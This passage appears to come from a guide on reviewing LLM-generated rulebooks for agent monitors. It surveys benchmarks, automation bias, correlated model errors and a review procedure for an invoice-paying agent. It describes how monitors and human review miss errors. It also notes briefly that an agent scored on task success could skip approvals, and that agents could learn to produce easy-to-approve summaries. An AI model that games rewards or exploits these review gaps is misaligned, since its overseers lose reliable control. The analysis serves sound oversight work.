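The most useful evidence about errors in the translation itself comes from ordinary software. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), a model translated 372 sentences about who may do what, such as which staff may read a prescription, into Rego, a language for access rules that programs can enforce. In the simplest version, the model received one sentence and a fixed instruction, with no examples.

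This version got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. A typical error was to write that access is refused by default and leave out the prohibition itself. Such a rule allows nothing on its own, but it doesn't override another rule that allows access. Suppose the invoice company has one rule that lets the finance team approve invoices and another meant to forbid contractors from doing so. If the second rule contains only the default, a contractor on the finance team can still approve invoices.

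The model also dropped conditions. It left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depend on one, such as letting people see only their own records, and the status condition in 44% of the policies that depend on one. In some translations, a phrase like "the assigned nurse" became any nurse. The invoice policy could go wrong in the same way if "the manager responsible for the supplier" became any manager.

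Losing a condition makes a prohibition too strict and a permission too lenient. In the airline example, the prohibition without its condition would make the monitor reject every refund. When a permission is too lenient, the people who benefit have little reason to complain.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's own system first fills in separate fields for the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, then checks them against the organisation's list of valid terms, and only then writes and tests the code. This preserved every ownership and status condition and reduced the share of wrong prohibitions to 12.5%. They also claim that their safeguards cut these failures to zero, which contradicts the 12.5%. The percentages may rest on very few policies, since 37.5% and 87.5% correct would fit three and seven prohibitions out of eight.

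Overall, 50.3% of the policies passed all the study's checks, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. A policy passes if its code compiles, meets style rules and gives the expected result in two tests, one where access should be allowed and one where it should be refused. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing doesn't establish that a policy fully agrees with the original sentence.

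### Three checks of the same case

Agent Gym keeps its rules book in plain language instead of converting it into code. Its investigation agent has a model apply the rules, and Omran and colleagues have the agent repeat the check three times because a model can reach different verdicts on the same case.

Whether repetition helps depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose that a single check wrongly flags 10% of acceptable cases and catches 80% of real violations, and that the three runs are independent. If the system stops a case only when all three runs flag it, the rates are:

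- false alarms: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%
- violations caught: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51.2%.

Other ways of combining the same three runs give very different results. The last two columns show their results on 10,000 invoices, of which the agent handled 100 wrongly.

| The system stops a case if | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
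| A single run flags it | 10% | 80% | 990 | 80 |
| All three runs flag it | 0.1% | 51.2% | 10 | 51 |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.8% | 89.6% | 277 | 90 |
| At least one of three flags it | 27.1% | 99.2% | 2,683 | 99 |

Requiring all three runs to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half of the violations. That may suit a check on the wording of emails to suppliers. For payments, a majority vote looks better on these numbers, since it raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer violations than a single run.

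The assumption of independence is optimistic, however, because all three runs use the same model, files and rules book. If a scan is hard to read or a rule is ambiguous, they will tend to make the same mistake. If they always agree, three runs perform exactly like one and cost three times as much. A company can measure how often the runs make the same mistake by running the check three times on cases that a person has already labelled.

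Even fully independent runs can't correct a mistake in the rule they apply. If the rulebook mistakenly says that only invoices above 5,000 euros need approval, all three runs will pass an unapproved payment of exactly 5,000. They will agree more reliably if the model follows the rulebook more closely.

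## Measuring whether a generated document is correct and complete

Agreement among three runs of a monitor shows only that the monitor applies its rules consistently. To check whether the rules are right, a company can test them on past runs that a person has already judged. It needs to count two things, because a useless set of rules can get a perfect score on either one alone.

### Acceptance and rejection

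Let *G* be a set of traces a person has labelled acceptable, *F* a set labelled as violations, and *A* the set of traces that pass every rule in the document. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of traces in it.

- Acceptance share = |*G* ∩ *A*| / |*G*|
- Rejection share = |*F* \ *A*| / |*F*|

A correct set of rules has an acceptance share of 100%, and a complete set has a rejection share of 100%. The reverse doesn't hold, because *G* and *F* are only samples.

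Suppose the invoice company has labelled 100 acceptable payments and 20 violations. In 12 of the violations the agent paid more than 5,000 euros without approval, in three it paid exactly 5,000 euros without approval, and in five it paid an approved invoice into the wrong bank account. Six of the acceptable payments are in Swiss francs, and none of the violations are.

| Rules in the document | Acceptance share | Rejection share |
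|---|---|---|
| Everything is allowed | 100% | 0% |
| No payments at all | 0% | 100% |
| Approval above 5,000 euros | 100% | 60% |
| Approval from 5,000 euros | 100% | 75% |
| Approval from 5,000 euros, and payments in euros only | 94% | 75% |
| Approval from 5,000 euros, and payments only to the supplier's registered account | 100% | 100% |

The rule that accepts everything passes the first test perfectly and fails the second completely. A single accuracy figure would hide this failure, because if one live payment in 100 is a violation, a monitor with no rules is right 99% of the time.

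Adding a rule can only shrink *A*, so it never raises the acceptance share or lowers the rejection share. If a team grades a pipeline only on the violations its rules catch, the pipeline can score higher by adding prohibitions, even ones the company doesn't want.

The rejection share also depends heavily on which violations are in *F*. Without the three payments of exactly 5,000 euros, the right and wrong thresholds would get the same score. The perfect result in the last row comes from only 20 violations, so at 95% confidence the rules could still miss up to 14% of violations like these.

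Real violations may be too rare for a good test. A tester can make more by altering acceptable traces, for instance by deleting a manager's approval of a payment, moving the approval to after the payment, or having a clerk give it instead. A person still has to judge each altered trace, because some changes are harmless.

### Postconditions for 420 functions

*POSTCONDBENCH* applies both tests to ordinary software, using 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects. Models write postconditions from a function's code, its documentation or both. The grading is stricter than the two shares, since a single surviving mutant makes a set incomplete, and each function has about 24 mutants. These are the results for a single attempt, averaged over the three kinds of input:

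| Model | Correct | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so which model ranks higher depends on which property is measured. Newer models would probably score higher on both. Complete postconditions were much harder to write for longer functions. When Claude worked from code alone, its postconditions were complete for 38.8% of functions under 20 lines but only 7.6% of those with 40 lines or more.

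The researchers examined 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude and classified one failure in each. In 54%, the model misused the specification language. For example, the Java notation has an operator for a variable's value before the function ran, and models applied it to variables that did not exist at that point. Another 34% contained claims that neither the code nor the documentation supports. One function is documented as removing repeated and trailing underscores, and Claude added that the result never *starts* with one. The remaining 12% contained slips such as mismatched brackets.

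Misuse of the language is the easiest of these to fix. Adding a short guide to the notation to the prompt raised GPT-5's share of correct sets from 52.0% to 76.7%, and of complete sets from 29.8% to 40.0%. With the same kind of input before and after, Claude's shares rose from 65.0% to 81.4% and from 23.7% to 28.3%. (The researchers instead compare Claude's results with its average over all three kinds of input.) A plain-language rules book avoids notation errors, but it can easily contain an invented claim like the one about underscores.

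The researchers also examined 50 cases in which correct postconditions failed to detect a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions didn't constrain the function's result enough. For a function that calculates the distance between two points, Claude's postconditions required the result to be a non-negative decimal number that is zero exactly when the points are identical. These conditions are correct, but a mutant can satisfy them and still return the wrong distance whenever the points differ. GPT-5's version gave the distance formula. A rules book for the invoice agent would have the same weakness if it listed the possible outcomes as "paid", "rejected" and "waiting for approval" without specifying which invoices get which.

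A company can learn only a limited amount about agents from this benchmark. It measures completeness only relative to the chosen mutants, and GPT-5's score rises from 25.5% to 33.1% when a random tenth of them is used. The researchers also dropped 111 of the 531 functions they sampled, because even experts could not readily write a complete set of postconditions for them. These included functions whose main effect is to write a log or send a message, and others that depend on chance or on several processes running at once, all of which are common in agents' work.

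Assuming that the existing code is right can also lead the benchmark to reject a correct postcondition and reward a wrong one. One standard way to make a mutant is to change `>` to `>=`, which would fix the bug in the invoice agent. If the developers had written a test expecting the agent to pay an invoice of exactly 5,000 euros without approval, the benchmark's procedure would treat the fixed program as the defective one. It would also mark a postcondition with the company's real threshold as incorrect, and could give full marks to one that copied the bug.

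The published scores also provide little information about threshold errors. When the researchers removed all mutants of this type from the Java half of the benchmark, the average completeness score did not change.

### A number with a leading zero

An omission is hard to notice because everything the document does say may be true. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ordinary programming. Its benchmark has 189 small tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and each task comes with a specification checked by people and examples of right and wrong results. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks.

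One task is to add two numbers stored as lists of digits, with the last digit first, so that [2, 1] means 12. o4-mini wrote a postcondition requiring that the output list isn't empty, every entry is a single digit, and the number has the right value. The reference specification also forbids leading zeros. Without that rule, o4-mini's postcondition accepts [2, 1, 0], which means 012.

A reviewer who checked the three requirements one at a time would find nothing to correct. Only the wrong result [2, 1, 0] exposes the gap, and a tester would include it only after thinking about leading zeros.

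Models sometimes write a rule that accepts every input. In another task, o4-mini had to specify which inputs a function may receive. Under the task description, neither of two lists may contain repeated numbers, and every number in the first must also be in the second. The model wrote "True", which permits any input.

(Papers in this field use the same words in different ways. Ye and colleagues call the postcondition without the leading-zero rule *unsound*, whereas Lahiri uses *soundness* for the opposite property, never rejecting acceptable behaviour. Anyone comparing published figures has to check the definitions first.)

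The two benchmarks also differ on whether reading the code helps a model. In *VERINA*, o4-mini scored 50.6% with the reference code added to the description and 51.0% with the description alone. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions for 17.7% of functions from documentation alone and 29.0% from code alone. The quality of the descriptions probably explains the difference, since *VERINA* uses descriptions expanded by hand, while *POSTCONDBENCH* uses whatever comments the developers left. A company with a thorough written policy may therefore gain less from having a model read the code than a company with a vague one.

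### Sixty rules that are each 95% likely to be right

These benchmarks grade the specification of one function at a time, but a rules book may contain dozens of rules. If each of *n* rules is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is *p*ⁿ. For 60 rules at 95% each, that is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

| Number of rules | Each 95% likely to be right | Each 99% | Each 99.9% |
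|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 54.7% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.6% | 90.5% |

Korn and colleagues measured 93.9% accuracy for requirements drawn from code. At that rate, a document with 60 rules would be entirely correct 2.3% of the time. For a 50% chance that every rule is correct, each rule would need about a 98.9% chance of being correct.

Errors in a real document are unlikely to be independent. A model that misunderstands how the company records approvals will probably get several approval rules wrong. The errors then cluster in fewer documents, and more documents have none. In the extreme case, 95% of documents would have no errors and the other 5% would have every rule wrong. But clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, which is three per document if there are 60 rules and each has a 95% chance of being correct.

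And even 60 correct rules can leave out a 61st that the company needs.

### Errors in 48 generated model cards

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, report both kinds of accuracy for a related type of document, the model card, which describes a machine-learning model, including its training data, intended uses and limitations. They removed the existing cards from 48 popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the remaining files and any associated papers. Gemini had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain an answer.

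Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each section against the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54.17%). The other 22 had one to three wrong sections each, averaging 1.41.

That comes to about 31 wrong sections. Each card has 34 sections, so roughly 98.1% of sections were right, yet nearly half of the cards contained an error. By the simple formula, we would expect a similar result, with about 52% of cards (0.981³⁴) having no errors.

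The true error rate could be higher. Toma and colleagues did not check the verdicts by hand, and one of the judges was the model that had written the cards. The judges saw only the files that a card cited, so they could easily miss a contradiction elsewhere. Toma and colleagues describe one such contradiction, in which the card for the speech-recognition model Whisper takes a technical setting of 80 from the associated paper, but the model's configuration file gives 128.

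A test of factual errors also does not penalize the answer "Insufficient information", so a card can be "entirely correct" and still lack what its readers most need. Seventeen generated cards left the description of the training data empty, compared with three of the original cards. Nine generated cards left the instructions on how to use the model empty, compared with none of the original cards.

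Errors matter more in a rules book than in a model card, which only describes a model, because a monitor may act on every line of the rules book. One wrong section in 34 is a nuisance in a model card, but a single wrong rule about approvals could block legitimate payments every day.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A company might prefer to test only whether a generated document is useful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did this with real agents. AGENTS.md is a common name for a file that describes how a software project is organised and how a coding agent should work on it. Developers can write the file themselves or have the agent generate it.

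The researchers collected 138 programming tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had already added such a file. Four combinations of coding agent and model attempted each task once with no file, once with a generated file and once with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed all the tests.

The agents did 7% better on average with the developers' files than with generated ones, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.038). But neither kind of file made a significant difference compared with no file. Success rose by 2.4% with the developers' files and fell by 2% with the generated ones. Gloaguen and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 7%, which is more than the sum of these two changes and may be a relative figure.

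The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more files, and the generated files raised costs by more than 20%. The researchers advise developers to leave out generated files for now and write down only what an agent couldn't learn from the project itself.

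This is direct evidence about agents, but it concerns a different use of a document. A coding agent can read the project, so a file that repeats what is in the code adds little, but a monitor that never reads the code may depend on that information. A coding agent can also work around a gap in its instructions, whereas a monitor without a rule against paying into the wrong account lets the payment through.

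Task success can reward the wrong behaviour. If the invoice company counted only the invoices its agent paid on time, an agent that skipped approvals would score higher than one that waited for a manager, so a document with the correct approval rule would lower the score. EvalAgent's main score has a similar weakness, since a program with the wrong criteria can still pass.

### Rebuilding the program from the document

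A *round-trip test* needs no labelled traces. A model describes a program, a second model call writes a new program from the description alone, and tests compare the two programs. Allamanis and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for evaluating models that work with code. If the new program behaves differently, the description may have left something out. For example, if a rules book omitted the approval rule, the rebuilt agent would pay 8,000 euros without asking, and the comparison would reveal the omission.

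The invoice agent's bug would pass, however:

1. The original code contains `amount > 5000`.
2. The first model writes that invoices above 5,000 euros need approval.
3. The second model turns this back into `amount > 5000`.
4. The two programs agree on every invoice, including one for exactly 5,000 euros.

If the first model had instead written the company's real policy, "5,000 euros or more", the rebuilt program would have required approval at exactly 5,000 euros, unlike the original. The test would score the correct document lower than the faulty one because it measures how well a document preserves the implemented behaviour, including the bug.

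Even as a test of faithfulness, it can pass an incomplete description or fail an accurate one. If the description leaves out a detail that most programs of this kind share, the second model may fill it in correctly and hide the omission. The second model can also make its own mistakes, which caused about half of the failed tests that Chen and colleagues traced.

Omran and colleagues propose the Spec-to-Note Gap, which applies the idea to a whole agent system. An agent is built from a specification, and a model then writes a note describing the finished agent. The gap is the difference between the original specification and the note. They compare it to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, so that any difference between the input and the reconstruction shows what the compression lost.

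Starting from the specification makes it possible to find the invoice bug. If the specification requires approval for "5,000 euros or more" and the note describes approval "above 5,000 euros", someone can investigate the discrepancy. But this requires a specification that people wrote independently of the code. Companies that turn to a bootstrap agent often have none, and the generated rules book can't serve as one because it describes the finished agent.

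The comparison also has to detect differences of two or three words. Toma and colleagues scored how similar in meaning their generated model cards were to the originals, with 1 meaning nearly identical. The average was 0.9, even though the judges found errors in 22 of the 48 cards. "Above 5,000 euros" and "5,000 euros or more" would probably also score as very similar. A more sensitive method would be to work out from each document what the agent should do with particular invoices, including one for exactly 5,000 euros, and list every case where the answers differ.

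## What human and model reviewers catch and miss

When two documents give different answers for an invoice of 5,000 euros, a reviewer has to decide which one is right. The writer of a document thinks about the agent's job and tries to recall every rule it needs, but a reviewer tends to think about what is already on the page.

### False statements and missing rules

Suppose the generated rulebook includes the rule that the agent pays approved invoices after 14 days, with a link to the source line of code. The finance manager can follow the link, with an engineer's help if necessary, and see whether the code supports the rule. If the rulebook has 60 rules, she has 60 checks to do, and she knows when she has finished.

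An omission, like the leading-zero rule missing from o4-mini's postcondition, gives the manager nothing to check. If the book has no rule about which bank account the agent may pay into, she needs to compare the book, item by item, with another source to notice the gap, such as the written policy or a record of past frauds. Even if she finds no gaps, that is weak evidence that the book is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so a clean result doesn't mean that the risk is low.

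### Reading compared with proof

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared human review with mathematical proof on ordinary programming exercises. Models had written a specification in Lean for each exercise, with a precondition and two versions of the postcondition. One states what a right answer is, and the other states the same condition in a form a computer can run on test cases. All the specifications had already passed tests and a review by model judges.

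One of the researchers, experienced with Lean, then compared 300 of these problems with their original descriptions, without a model's help. To record an error, the reviewer had to supply a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the programs correct revealed one more, bringing the total to 22 (7.3%). The easy problems had the highest error rate (7 of 72). These numbers are too small to rank the difficulty levels, but they don't justify skipping review of the simple rules.

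The researchers also tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agree on every valid input. They compared the two methods on 14 errors in the specifications. (This is a separate count from the 22 problems, some of which had errors only in the program.)

| How the researchers found the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Both human review and attempted proof | 3 |
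| Attempted proof only | 2 |

The overlap is small because the methods check different things. The reviewer compares the specification with the task description, while the proof compares the two versions of the postcondition. If a model misinterprets the task and writes the same mistake into both versions, the versions agree and the proof succeeds. This happened with all nine errors that only the reviewer found.

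Proof is better at finding text that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. One postcondition that the reviewer had passed contained a clause of the form `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`. A person would probably read it as "for every position *i* below *n*, *A* is true exactly when *B* is". Lean reads it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. For positions at or beyond *n*, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the clause requires *B* to be true there too. As a result, the postcondition rejected every possible answer.

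The invoice company could have both problems. If the rules book and the YAML file both wrongly set the threshold at "above 5,000 euros", a program that compares them will find no conflict. If the rules book is right but the YAML file has the wrong comparison sign, a manager who reads only the book will miss the error.

In a second study, two reviewers examined 100 specifications written by two models that Wang and colleagues had trained for the task. All 100 had passed the automatic checks, and the reviewers confirmed 90 of them. Each of the other ten left out a limit on the permitted inputs, such as a range of values or a time format. Random tests had missed these errors because random inputs rarely reach the edge of a missing limit. The reviewers agreed on all 20 of the specifications that both of them read. They could check each specification against a written list of the exercise's input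 limits, which the finance manager may not have.

### Finding requirements that someone has deleted

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other things, whether models can find omissions without such a list. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers the work of coding agents and has three tests of 100 cases each.

- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers deleted several requirements from a document that describes a software project, 484 in total. The model reads the shortened document and the code, and has to report important behaviour that the document doesn't mention. One deleted requirement might be how to score unanswered questions in a test.
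- In *SilentSwap*, the document is complete but the code differs from it in five places, and the project's existing tests still pass.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses records of real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

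Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the ordinary files and then with a tool called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For code, the tool uses fixed rules to sort pieces of evidence into conditions, operations and results. It connects related pieces and shows the model the ones relevant to the document, with links to the source. Two other models assigned the scores below, which run from 0 to 1.

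| Test | What the score measures | Ordinary files | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the deleted requirements (F1) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Describing the changed behaviour | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision to check | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

The SpecGAP result is the most relevant to a rules book, and even recent models did poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.46 with the ordinary files and 0.51 with the graph. These scores may be somewhat too low, because any large program does things that its documentation leaves out, and a model could lose marks for reporting a real gap that the researchers didn't create. However, every missing requirement in this test is visible in the code. If a programmer had never written a rule against paying the wrong account, the code would give a model no such clue.

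FeedbackTrace's cases come from users' objections, so they include no harmful decisions that the users failed to notice, which are the ones a company most needs a reviewer to catch.

Models also did worse on longer cases. In FeedbackTrace, three of the models identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases in the shortest third, but in 42% of cases in the longest third.

### When people trust the draft

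People who review automated work are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. This bias can lead a reviewer of a generated document to make errors of commission (accepting a wrong statement) and errors of omission (missing a problem because the system didn't flag it).

The strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task and on who does it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to paid online participants who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. In the four that found none, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Three more studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence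 of the bias than the rest. (The survey's groups of studies with bias add up to ten rather than nine, so it may have counted one twice.) A finance manager who must answer for a wrong payment is therefore probably a better reviewer than a contractor with a checklist, although the survey didn't cover anyone reviewing specifications.

The evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who use AI, cites one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. It also cites research suggesting that difficulty checking an output may contribute to the bias, which is a reason to avoid rules that only an engineer can trace to their source.

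Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give a picture of review in real work. They interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched it run, and in the final review they used four shortcuts:

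- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed summaries, file names or function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, having reviewed every line and found that they "looked legit".

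That developer read every line and still couldn't judge the language. A manager who reads every line of a YAML file might not be able to judge it either. The first shortcut would also be tempting with a rules book, because the book is much easier to read than the agent's code. A reviewer might come to treat approving the book as approving the agent.

Other developers were stricter, and one insisted on approving every line. But several found it slow to understand code they hadn't written, and some felt they had to review everything again whenever the agent fixed something. The study didn't measure how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so habits may have changed since.

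### Models that accept reassurance

A model doesn't get tired, so a company may want one to check the draft before a person sees it. But *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models too can defer to automated evidence, depending on what the evidence claims. The study had models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, each of which had a flawed version and a fixed one. The functions came with notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, and the researchers falsified some of them. The falsified notes were either *false assurances*, which claimed that a flawed function had a safety check it lacked, or *false alarms*, which claimed that a fixed function lacked a check it had.

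The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%. In its written answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which suggests that it looked for a check when told one was missing but often didn't when told one existed.

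Liu and Gao repeated the experiment with seven other models. Four of them detected significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did no significant harm to any. One of the seven flagged almost every function as flawed regardless of the notes.

A rules book contains many assurances, such as "The agent verifies the supplier's bank account before every payment." A model reviewer might accept this one without looking for the verification, and source links alone may not prevent that. In one variant of the experiment, Liu and Gao printed the cited line of code beside each note. This did not reduce the harm from false assurances, even though some lines plainly contradicted the notes. For example, one note described a check on a number, but the cited line was `return -1;`.

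Rewording the notes didn't reliably help either. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but on new functions the gain was smaller and not significant. A more successful method separates the checking from the final judgement:

1. One model call tests each note against the code and quotes the line that settles the matter.
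2. A second call receives the confirmed notes, along with a separate list of the notes that the code contradicts.
3. The second call then decides whether the function has a flaw.

On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, showing the contradicted notes had worked better than silently removing them.

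These tests used single functions and invented notes, so the effect may differ in size for rulebooks. The method also works only for claims that can be checked against the code, such as the statement about bank accounts, not for questions about what the company wants.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's error

One developer in the interviews gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. That is reasonable if the agents make mistakes independently, but they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports test results for 349 models in one collection and 71 in another. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and the overlap was larger for more accurate models and for those with features in common, so a better model is not necessarily a more independent reviewer. In an extreme case, two models from different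 companies agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had not disclosed any connection.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured something similar in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has error correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

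*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, independent opinions. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. The figure of 1.2 is only an illustration because it comes from forecasting rather than specification review, but it shows how little a second and third opinion can add when the errors are shared.

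Reviewers can also make the same error because they read the same file, as the three runs of Agent Gym's investigation agent do. A second model that reads the policy instead of the code may therefore be more useful for finding a wrong threshold than a stronger model that reads the same files.

### Whether human review becomes a formality

The main reason for human review is that people know things no file contains. Only the people responsible for the agent can settle what it should do. In *AUXSPEC*, a person found nine errors that remained after tests, review by model judges and a valid proof.

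*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that human review can easily exist in name only. Agents produce more material than people can follow and keep asking for permission, so users start to approve requests without paying close attention. The paper also raises a longer-term worry that goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a system becomes more reliable, the people who oversee it step in less often and get less practice, so they are least prepared for the rare failure that needs them. If developers also train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

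The position paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives its user results to assess, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions during a long plan. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, it replies that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Both replies are reasonable, but the claim that overseeing agents damages people's ability to do it goes further than the evidence, which comes partly from self-reports and early research into other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model.

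Reviewing a rules book should also be easier than supervising a running agent, because the text doesn't change during the review, no payment is waiting for approval, and the reviewer can stop for the day. At five minutes per rule, 60 rules take five hours, which is manageable once. But if the pipeline redrafts the whole book after every code change and the manager has an hour for each review, she has one minute per rule, and the review could well become a formality.

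Evidence from other kinds of work supports some measures. According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations help when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone, but in other settings they can increase over-reliance. Before opening the draft, the finance manager could therefore write down the approval threshold and the payments she would never allow, regardless of the order of the other checks or who signs off. She could also use this list to find omissions in the draft. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that make them work this way.

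They did not test most of the other measures they propose, including breaks, rotating reviewers and tracking review times. Of these, planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them best fits a rules book. To test for omissions, a colleague could remove ten rules from a copy of the draft, much as Sun and colleagues did in SpecGAP. If the manager notices four of the ten, her detection rate is about 40%. If she also finds two genuine omissions, the draft probably had about 2 / 0.4 = 5, of which about three are still missing. That estimate is probably too low, because a model managed to write the ten deleted rules, and the genuine omissions may be harder to think of.

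## A review procedure before the rules take effect

Planted errors can show how carefully a reviewer reads, but the company still has to find the real errors in its generated rules book. Reviewers can find some of them only by consulting the written policy, and others only by running the monitor. The eight-step sequence below is a recommendation, although researchers have tested several of its techniques, mostly on ordinary software.

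The table traces one faulty rule from the invoice company's rulebook: "Invoices above 5,000 euros require a manager's approval." The company's policy requires approval for invoices of 5,000 euros or more.

| Step | What happens to the faulty rule | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List prohibitions before opening the draft | May expose the error, if the manager remembers the exact threshold | Recommendation, drawing on research into AI advice |
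| 2. Attach a source link to every rule | Passes, because the link leads to `amount > 5000` | Quotation checks tested on components of agents |
| 3. Label each rule as stated, observed or inferred | Gets the label "observed", so nobody has confirmed it yet | Recommendation |
| 4. Compare the draft with a policy source the generator didn't see | **Error found** | Tested on ordinary software |
| 5. Replay labelled traces | Passes, unless a trace has an invoice for exactly 5,000 euros | Used in tests of agent monitors |
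| 6. Add boundary cases and known faults | **Error found**, if the expected result comes from the policy | Tested on ordinary software |
| 7. Run the monitor without power to act | Probably passes | Recommendation |
| 8. Approve a fixed version | Passes | Recommendation; Agent Gym has a related design |

Steps 4 and 6 find the error because someone brings in the policy from outside the pipeline.

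### Starting with a blank page

The finance manager first writes her own list of forbidden payments. She can work from a list of the agent's tools, which a program can produce without revealing any of the generated rules. For each tool that changes something, she can consider who may use it, for how much money and for whose benefit.

She then looks for each of her prohibitions in the rules book. The threshold error is harder to catch this way than a missing rule, because if she wrote only "large invoices", the faulty rule will seem to match.

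An internal auditor can write a second list without seeing the manager's, and comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how many prohibitions both forgot. Suppose the manager lists 12 prohibitions and the auditor 10, with 8 in common. If the two lists are independent, the total is about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the lists contain 14 different prohibitions, so about one is missing. The number missing is probably higher, because two people at the same company tend to overlook the same things.

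### Source links and labels

Next, every rule gets a link to the passage cited as support. A program can confirm that the quoted passage exists, as in the study of agent skills by Wu and colleagues, but a person or a separate model call still has to judge whether the passage supports the rule. The threshold rule passes both checks.

The labels record what kind of support a rule has:

- *Stated*: a policy, prompt or other text gives the rule in words.
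- *Observed*: the code or the past runs behave this way.
- *Inferred*: the model concluded it from indirect evidence.

A program should assign the first two labels based on the type of the linked file, because the generator may label its own rules too confidently. Any rule without a direct source is labeled "inferred". Rules from prompts need a note, since an engineer may have copied a policy into a prompt incorrectly.

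The threshold rule links only to code and past outputs, so it counts as "observed" and goes on the list for the next step.

### Spot checks on 60 rules

Instead of spending five hours on all 60 rules, the manager may prefer to check a random sample. Suppose three of the 60 are wrong. If she checks *n* rules, the chance that she misses all three is

(60 − *n*)(59 − *n*)(58 − *n*) / (60 × 59 × 58)

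The chance that none of the rules she checks is wrong is 5.2% for 37 rules and 4.5% for 38, so she has to check 38 to have at least a 95% chance of including a wrong one.

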